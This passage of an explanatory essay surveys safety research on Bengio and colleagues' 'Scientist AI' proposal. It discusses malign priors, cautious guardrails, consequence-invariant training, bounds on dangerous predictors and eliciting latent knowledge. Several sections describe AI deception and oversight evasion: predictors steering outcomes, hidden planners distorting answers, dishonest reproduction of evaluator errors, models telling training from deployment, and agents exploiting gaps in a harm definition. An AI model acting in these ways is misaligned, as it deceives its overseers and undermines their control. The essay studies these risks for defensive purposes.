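A long review under Xu's post argues that the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to estimate which civilisations would simulate such a learner. A powerful AI system could then conclude that it was probably in a simulation and predict what the simulators wanted it to see. It wouldn't have to run a universe until life evolves, which no trained network has enough computing power to do. Another commenter doubts that an argument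 this speculative could ever justify more than 95 per cent confidence.

Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* claims that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse. This claim is broader because it could be true without any simulated civilisations. The case that networks would be vulnerable to strategic hypotheses rests on argument rather than experiments, and is much weaker than the case about Solomonoff's prior.

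The same pattern can occur in ordinary data, for instance when a fraudster gives honest advice for years to prepare for one large theft. Two remedies apply whenever plausible hypotheses agree about the past but disagree about the next decision.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design a program that imitates a person, called the demonstrator, and asks for help when it is unsure. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps the nth model, π_n, if

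w(π_n | h) ≥ α Σ w(π_m | h)

Here h is the history so far, w is a model's posterior weight, and the sum runs over π_n and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models. The imitator then takes action a with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator:

P(take action a) = min π(a | h)

P(ask) = 1 − Σ min π(a | h)

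Each minimum is over the models it has kept, and the sum runs over all the actions.

Suppose the demonstrator is an engineer who decides whether to run the program from the earlier example. The direct model gives a probability of 0.05 that the engineer will run it, and the strategic model gives 0.99. The imitator runs the program with probability 0.05, declines with probability 0.01 and asks the engineer with probability 0.94. If it asks and the engineer declines, the strategic model's posterior drops from 0.9 to about 0.09, as in the earlier example, but the disaster does not happen.

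The method works only if the true model stays among those the imitator keeps. Cohen and colleagues prove that it always does with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now the true model's prior. With a prior of one in a million and an α of one in a billion, that is 99.9 per cent. They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often:

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, and |A| is the number of possible actions. With two actions and the same α and w, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10^34. The bound guarantees that asking eventually becomes rare, but it doesn't provide a useful timetable.

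The imitator did far better than this in a small simulation. The demonstrator chose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who quit if they noticed that the recommendations no longer suited them. The imitator started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or with about 4 per cent of the clients' requests. No client quit in any of the runs.

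The guarantees assume that the true demonstrator is on the imitator's list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. Someone must also be available to answer the imitator's questions, and the designers have to set α below a prior they can only estimate. If the direct hypothesis really takes 330 bits to describe, α must be below 2^−330, and the imitator may then keep so many models that it rarely acts without asking for help.

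### Acting on the most worrying hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar set of leading hypotheses to decide whether an action is safe. They imagine a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true probability.

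Real theories aren't equally plausible, so they restrict the committee to theories that pass the same α test. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ max P(H | x, τ, D)

Here H is the specified harm, x is the situation and proposed action, D is the data so far, τ* is the true theory, and the maximum is over the theories that pass the test. In the disaster example, the average probability of harm is about 0.10, but the maximum is 0.95. A guardrail that rejects actions with more than a 0.2 chance of harm would reject running the program only if the guardrail used the maximum.

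If the observations are independent draws from an unchanging process, checking only the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm is eventually enough. In the example, that theory is the direct hypothesis, since 0.1 × 0.95 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. If the direct hypothesis had a posterior of 0.001, the rule would select the strategic hypothesis instead. The theorem does not specify when the rule becomes safe, and the assumption of independent draws fits poorly when the data come from agents who are waiting for the right moment.

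Bengio and colleagues tested the drawbacks of this caution in a simulated game with ten slot machines. An agent tried to win as much as possible in up to 25 turns, but a payout above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large α, explosions were frequent. With intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the posterior average, and was sometimes worse on both safety and reward.

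Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10 per cent per turn. Taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion, so limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk.

Using the maximum also lets any plausible theory block an action. Strategic agents inside a hypothesis could exploit this by making it predict disaster from any action they dislike. The imitator gets an answer to learn from whenever its models disagree, but a guardrail that blocks an action never observes whether the action would have been harmless, so the hypothesis may keep its weight. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe actions.

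Theories can also differ on whether H means actual harm or recorded harm. They make the same predictions until someone tampers with the records, so earlier data can't distinguish them. A cautious guardrail can keep both theories. If the actual-harm theory counts tampering as harm, the system can try to avoid the first instance of it.

### Modelling a malicious agent without being one

In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one". They argue that conditioning on data gives the posterior no goals concerning its own published answers, and that if a malicious agent became the leading explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking for explanations. They also expect such a posterior to be cautious, because a good model of a malicious agent assigns a high probability to the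 harm that agent would do.

This is a good answer for the fraudster, whose future theft is an event in the world the learner is describing. It is less convincing for Christiano's inhabitants, because their hypothesis outputs the false forecast itself, a 0.01 probability of disaster. Giving that hypothesis more weight makes the learner less cautious.

Bengio and colleagues' argument therefore also depends on the prior. They suggest that under a broad prior favouring short descriptions, few causal models would contain the coordinated structure needed for a difficult, harmful plan. But Christiano argues that a few very short programs could outweigh many longer ones, so such models could be rare and still outweigh the rest. The Scientist AI's data format gives it some protection, because explanations must be readable statements about the world. An explanation in terms of another universe should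 look strange to an auditor if the system states it openly. Whether a trained network might conceal goals of its own is a separate question.

### Posteriors and ensembles

Researchers also disagree about whether approximating a posterior would protect people better than using an ensemble. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreements indicate uncertainty. Bengio favours the posterior because it keeps plausible explanations that ordinary training can drop.

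Critics reply that a posterior is only as good as its prior. If the prior is the one implicit in training neural networks, a large ensemble of networks should contain much the same hypotheses as the posterior, including the same mistaken patterns. If a different prior would work better, engineers could adjust ordinary training to favour it. They also see no reason why a posterior would include honest hypotheses that an ensemble lacked.

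Defenders of explicit posteriors accept that ensembles could converge with them in the limit, but say that the ensemble might have to be enormous. Suppose the hypothesis that correctly predicts harm has a posterior of 0.01, and each network in an ensemble is a random draw from the posterior. Five networks have a 5 per cent chance of including that hypothesis, and about 300 are needed for a 95 per cent chance. A learner with an explicit posterior could include it in the committee at once if α were small enough. Defenders also hope that a Bayesian learner would be easier to prove theorems about and would have a more readable prior.

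That advantage depends on finding the hypothesis. An approximate posterior can miss it just as an ensemble can, and then neither the average nor the maximum will reflect the danger. Even if the learner finds it, averaging offers little protection, because a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.01 can raise the estimated probability of harm by at most 0.01. The strongest argument for using the posterior is therefore that it could guide a search for plausible hypotheses that predict harm. Bengio and colleagues list making that search efficient as another open problem. Their slot-machine experiment had at most 1,024 theories, few enough to check them all, and didn't compare the posterior with an ensemble.

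## Training a predictor to describe agents without becoming one

A Bayesian learner can give weight to hypotheses about scheming agents without scheming itself. Training could still produce a network that uses its answers to pursue goals of its own. The Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system that predicts agents accurately and is very unlikely to pursue such goals.

### Predicting a fraudster and writing as one

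Suppose a language model reads the first half of a fraudster's email and gives a probability of 0.8 that the fraudster will ask for a bank transfer in the next sentence. A bank could use that forecast to block the email. But a program could also use the same model's forecasts to finish the email, by repeatedly adding a likely next sentence, and then send it.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model trained only to match human text has no goals as a predictor, but that sampling text from it often produces goal-directed behaviour because the people it imitates have goals. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. A chess program, for example, is goal-directed because it plays to win, but it has few affordances because it can only move pieces. The researchers want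 the Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

Companies often post-train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects prediction by comparing models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even in conversations with assistants. Training both versions further on each collection did not close the gap.

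The RLHF models were much better at predicting their own text. On average, they gave the most likely next token a probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. When the researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, an RLHF model's answers to the same prompt shared long passages in the same order, with different text between them.

Li and colleagues suggest that this reflects a basic trade-off. To write a long, coherent answer, a model needs its own later text to be predictable, but to predict other people's documents, it has to allow for the many ways they might continue. A network of fixed size therefore can't be the best at both. Li and colleagues argue for this but don't prove it, and their experiments covered only a few models and one training method.

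Later studies of human choices support part of it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of an original model and the assistant trained from it, on more than 10,000 decisions people made in multi-round games such as bargaining. The original models beat the assistants at predicting these decisions by nearly ten to one. The assistants did better on lotteries, single-round games and the first round of longer games, where people's choices more often match textbook recommendations. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that the gap in human likeness between original and instruction-tuned models has grown across generations of the Qwen family, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5 on a standardised scale where 0.2 is conventionally considered a small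 difference.

Acting well and predicting people well don't always conflict. In *CogJev* (2026), a model called Nox acted more accurately than any other open model on one task, but its predictions of people's choices were worse than guessing. On another task, it was the best open model at both acting and predicting people's choices.

These results are a reason to keep a predictor separate from whatever acts on its predictions, but they don't show that a model trained only to predict will have no goals, which is what the Scientist AI's designers need to establish.

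### The Predictor and the Explainer

Let Q(y | x) be the Predictor's probability for a statement y in a context x, and P the exact posterior. The training objective J that Bengio and colleagues require then satisfies

J(P) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q

The proposal leaves the formula for J open. The network starts from random values instead of an existing language model, so it doesn't begin with habits learned from imitating people. It also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over several answers.

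The Predictor can answer at once or with help from the Explainer's hidden statements. Suppose the question is whether a shop will open tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes that tomorrow is a public holiday. If the Predictor gives the holiday a probability of 0.2, and the shop a 0.1 chance of opening on a holiday and 0.95 otherwise, the answer should be

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.78

If the Predictor's immediate answer was 0.95, its probabilities contradict one another. The exact posterior has no such contradictions, so training can reduce the error by removing them. People can also inspect the Explainer's statements.

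Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the Predictor has to be neutral. The Explainer can propose misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor evaluates them properly. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover. An unhelpful Explainer could still leave out a consideration that the Predictor would not find on its own.

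### Consequence-invariant training

In the bank example, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy could do better by causing a run. Engineers could create the same incentive without meaning to. If they released two versions of a forecaster and kept whichever had the lower log loss, they might keep one that causes bank runs.

Consequence-invariant training excludes this kind of selection. Training may not reward, penalise or choose a Predictor because of the effects its published answers have, or that anyone expects them to have. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. Engineers may record what happened after publication and include it in the data for a later Predictor, but they can't use it to choose between versions of the current one. A company under commercial pressure may find this difficult, since it would normally keep whichever version worked best for its customers.

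Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. It uses shuffles, which rearrange the possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if every shuffle σ leaves its answers the same:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The exact posterior provably treats equivalent futures alike, but a randomly initialised network will almost certainly treat some of them differently by chance. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must be as likely to make a given change to a Predictor as to make the shuffled version of that change to the shuffled Predictor.

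In their main example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the published probability of a rise is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. Suppose the number starts at 0. One shuffle swaps every rise with a fall, turning each possible future into its mirror image. For a consequence-invariant Predictor, the probability of a rise when the number is at z and the probability of a rise when it is at −z must therefore add up to 1. The table shows the probabilities of a rise that three Predictors publish.

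| Current number | Steers to 10 | Steers to 10 or −10, whichever is on the same side | Steers to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| −5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 15 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Consequence-invariant? | No | Yes | Yes |

The first Predictor fails because its probabilities at 5 and −5 add up to 1.5. An invariant Predictor that pulls the number toward 10 on one side of zero must pull it equally toward −10 on the other, so it can't favour 10 over −10.

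The third Predictor satisfies the condition because zero is its own mirror image. If the number were a price, the condition would rule out pushing it up to a chosen level but not holding it where it started. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe a version in which the number moves around a ring, from a starting point drawn at random after the Predictor is released. All positions are then equivalent, so an invariant Predictor can't steer toward any of them.

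The strength of the protection depends on which symmetries are available. A bank run and a normal day at the bank are not symmetric, because they have different probabilities and causes. Shuffling the underlying chance events can turn a future with a run into one without a run, but the result may be too complicated to state as a query, in which case the condition doesn't constrain the Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat that they have not analysed.

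### A bound on dangerous Predictors

A network might also become dangerous by accident somewhere between its random starting point and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if publishing its answers through the Guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with publishing nothing. They group Predictors into loss bands, each containing Predictors with about the same training loss. At every step of training,

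P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

The proof is that the overall chance is an average of the shares in the different bands, and an average can't exceed the largest share. The argument therefore depends on R and C being small, which nobody has proved. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be calculated directly in practice. For the low-loss bands that matter most, R can't easily be measured by sampling either, because random initialisation almost never produces an accurate Predictor.

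| What the safety argument needs | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band (small R) | A geometric argument with its own assumptions |
| Training doesn't concentrate on them (small C) | No training signal rewards harm, but accidental correlations are possible |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail | Assumed, or checked for each use |
| Nobody has chosen the prior or data to cause harm | Assumed |

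The third condition doesn't follow from checking each answer separately, because small risks add up, as they did in the slot-machine game.

The argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors, and excludes misuse and honest mistakes. For example, a mental-health chatbot could gradually harm its users while the Predictor, acting as a guardrail, keeps judging its replies safe. Suppose this takes 100 wrong judgements for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 would make any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share of dangerous Predictors could be as high as one in 100, because a single false belief that slow manipulation is harmless could cause all 10,000 errors.

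### The geometry of rare errors

Bengio and colleagues support the claim that R is small with a lemma about a simplified loss band. We can picture each Predictor as an arrow starting at the posterior, with one dimension for each independent way in which its answers could be wrong. All the arrows in the band have the same length, and every direction is equally probable, which is what isotropic means. Of the d dimensions, m are relevant to the harm. Let v be the share of an arrow's squared length that lies in those m dimensions. On average v is m/d, and for any threshold c above that average,

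P(v ≥ c) ≤ exp[−(d/2) D(c ‖ m/d)]

D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Suppose 20 of 10,000 dimensions are relevant to the harm, and a Predictor is dangerous if v, the share of its error in those 20 dimensions, is at least 0.1. The average of v is 0.002, so a dangerous Predictor has at least 50 times the average share. D(0.1 ‖ 0.002) is about 0.298, and multiplying by 5,000 gives a bound of about e^−1491 on the probability that a Predictor is dangerous, or less than one in 10^647.

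This assumes that every direction is equally probable. In a real network, the loss may hardly change along some directions, which researchers call flat. A Predictor can then be much further from the posterior along those directions and still be in the same band.

Suppose errors in the 20 harmful dimensions add only a hundredth as much to the loss as equal errors elsewhere, and that the loss grows with the square of the error. The arrows can then extend ten times as far in the harmful dimensions. If we stretch the original sphere of arrows accordingly, the typical value of v becomes

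20 × 100 / (20 × 100 + 9,980) ≈ 0.17

This is already above the threshold of 0.1. About 94 per cent of the predictors in the band would be dangerous, although the number of dimensions hasn't changed.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that their bound can fail in this way, so they require training to give substantial weight to questions about safety. Errors on those questions then increase the loss. This should help, but it doesn't ensure that every harmful combination of errors will increase the loss substantially. Their full bound also allows for several harmful patterns, an uneven starting distribution, and features of training that correlate with danger, each of which weakens the bound.

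The pressure to model agents suggests another way errors could be correlated. A single aversion to meat explained orders in sixty restaurants because it applied in all of them. If a network contained a small planning mechanism with a goal, that mechanism could similarly coordinate thousands of wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies whatever causes the errors, and that consequence-invariant training does not reward such a mechanism for reaching its goal. The first point is correct, but it leaves open how common such mechanisms are among accurate networks, and therefore how large R and C are.

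### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system could also learn something and fail to report it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't check.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal diagrams to state the problem precisely. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. A system with no reason to doubt a jammed wind gauge may honestly but wrongly answer that there is no wind. For a sufficiently capable and well-informed system, the honest answer is also the truthful one, so rewarding correct answers might seem to be enough.

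Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and developers reward a system for giving the same labels. The system could learn to judge the code, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both strategies earn the same reward. But if a later piece of code has a bug the engineer would miss, a system that learned to predict the engineer will call that code correct.

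Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible under the training objective is dishonest, because it has to reproduce those mistakes. They also prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce a system that predicts the evaluator. A training method that selects only for capability cannot guarantee an honest system.

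The second theorem shows that some training methods can't guarantee an honest system, but it doesn't show that a dishonest one is likely. It applies only to methods that are indifferent between honest and dishonest systems, so it doesn't cover a method that favours honest ones, perhaps because they are simpler. It also doesn't cover methods that inspect a system's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The proof assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it might not be clear what an honest answer would be.

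Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI, but they don't apply exactly. Nobody rewards the Predictor for giving answers that an evaluator approves. Its data format also distinguishes "the code is correct" from "an engineer said the code is correct", and a Predictor that treated the two as the same would not match the posterior. But training covers a limited number of questions and never reaches the exact minimum loss, so two Predictors with the same loss could still give different answers about the subtle bug.

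In Bengio and colleagues' approach, the probabilities of the Explainer's stated explanations determine the final answer. A plausible explanation that doesn't support the answer creates a contradiction and increases the loss.

They accept that this solves only part of the problem. A network might have beliefs that it can't express in words, or contain a hidden planner that produces consistent explanations while distorting a few important answers. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution, because a hidden planner would have to make many coordinated errors to cause the kinds of harm they consider. Honesty about dangerous topics therefore also depends on R and C.

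### Learning causes without acting

Many scientific questions require experiments. If people who take a certain vitamin live longer, the vitamin may help them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Observing millions of people might not show which is true, but giving the vitamin to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves could. Critics can therefore argue that a system without goals will never learn how the world works, or that systems that do experiments will surpass it.

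Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI has no drive to experiment. If two theories fit all the data equally well, it averages their predictions and doesn't try to find out which is right. It can still learn from other people's experiments, since its data include their results. Bengio and colleagues add that people or the Scaffold can choose experiments, search databases and call other programs. The results become data for the Predictor, and nobody trains the Predictor to influence what happens.

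This is a good answer to the claim that learning about causes requires an agent, because the system that learns from an experiment doesn't have to be the one that chose it. It is less convincing about competition, because someone still has to choose the experiments, and progress may be slower if people do. If a trained program chooses them, that program acts on the world and needs a safety argument too. Bengio and colleagues propose rewarding such a program only for making the Predictor more accurate, but they leave the design of agents outside their paper's scope.

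### Dangerous answers from an honest predictor

A predictor with no goals can still be used to pursue one. Suppose a program is designed to get an official to resign and has three possible messages to send. The Predictor estimates that the messages would lead to a resignation with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the program sends the third. The Predictor's estimates were all honest, but together the program and the Predictor make an effective agent. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor this way.

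Answers can also contain dangerous information or plans. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, and they suggest that two rules might make a public version safe. Users could ask only factual questions, and they couldn't ask how agents would behave. The second rule is meant to block questions such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the system would estimate how much harm an answer might do and filter out the riskiest questions.

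These rules would stop public users from asking whether depositors are likely to panic or whether a patient will keep taking a medicine, although predictions like these are much of what makes modelling agents useful. The rules would also miss dangerous questions that don't mention people, such as some questions about chemical reactions. The harm filter would have to provide most of the protection, and it would need to recognise a dangerous project split into many harmless-looking questions.

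The designers also have to specify which harms the Guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because it affects only the Guardrail and the Predictor isn't trained to get around it. But if the Guardrail checks a powerful agent, that agent may look for gaps in the definition.

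*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one safeguard among several. In its example, an agent proposes installing a software update. The Predictor would estimate the risk, while independent checks and operational controls would cover some of the cases it gets wrong.

### Progress toward a test

The published case for the Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were building the system in stages and evaluating each component. The July paper's future work includes finding out whether the data format works as intended, whether the Predictor avoids unjustified confidence, and how common dangerous Predictors are. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

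LawZero reports that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can often identify which sentence they were processing when researchers disturbed their internal activity. One of these disturbances, dropout, is also used in training. A model that can detect it might be able to distinguish training from normal use and behave differently in each. The Predictor's lack of memory between queries wouldn't prevent this, because the signal would be present within a single query.

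Bengio and colleagues propose first testing the whole approach more cheaply by retraining an existing language model with their data format and objective, then comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. They also suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because a search can easily miss a one-in-a-million Predictor and the safety argument may hold only if dangerous ones are far rarer than that.
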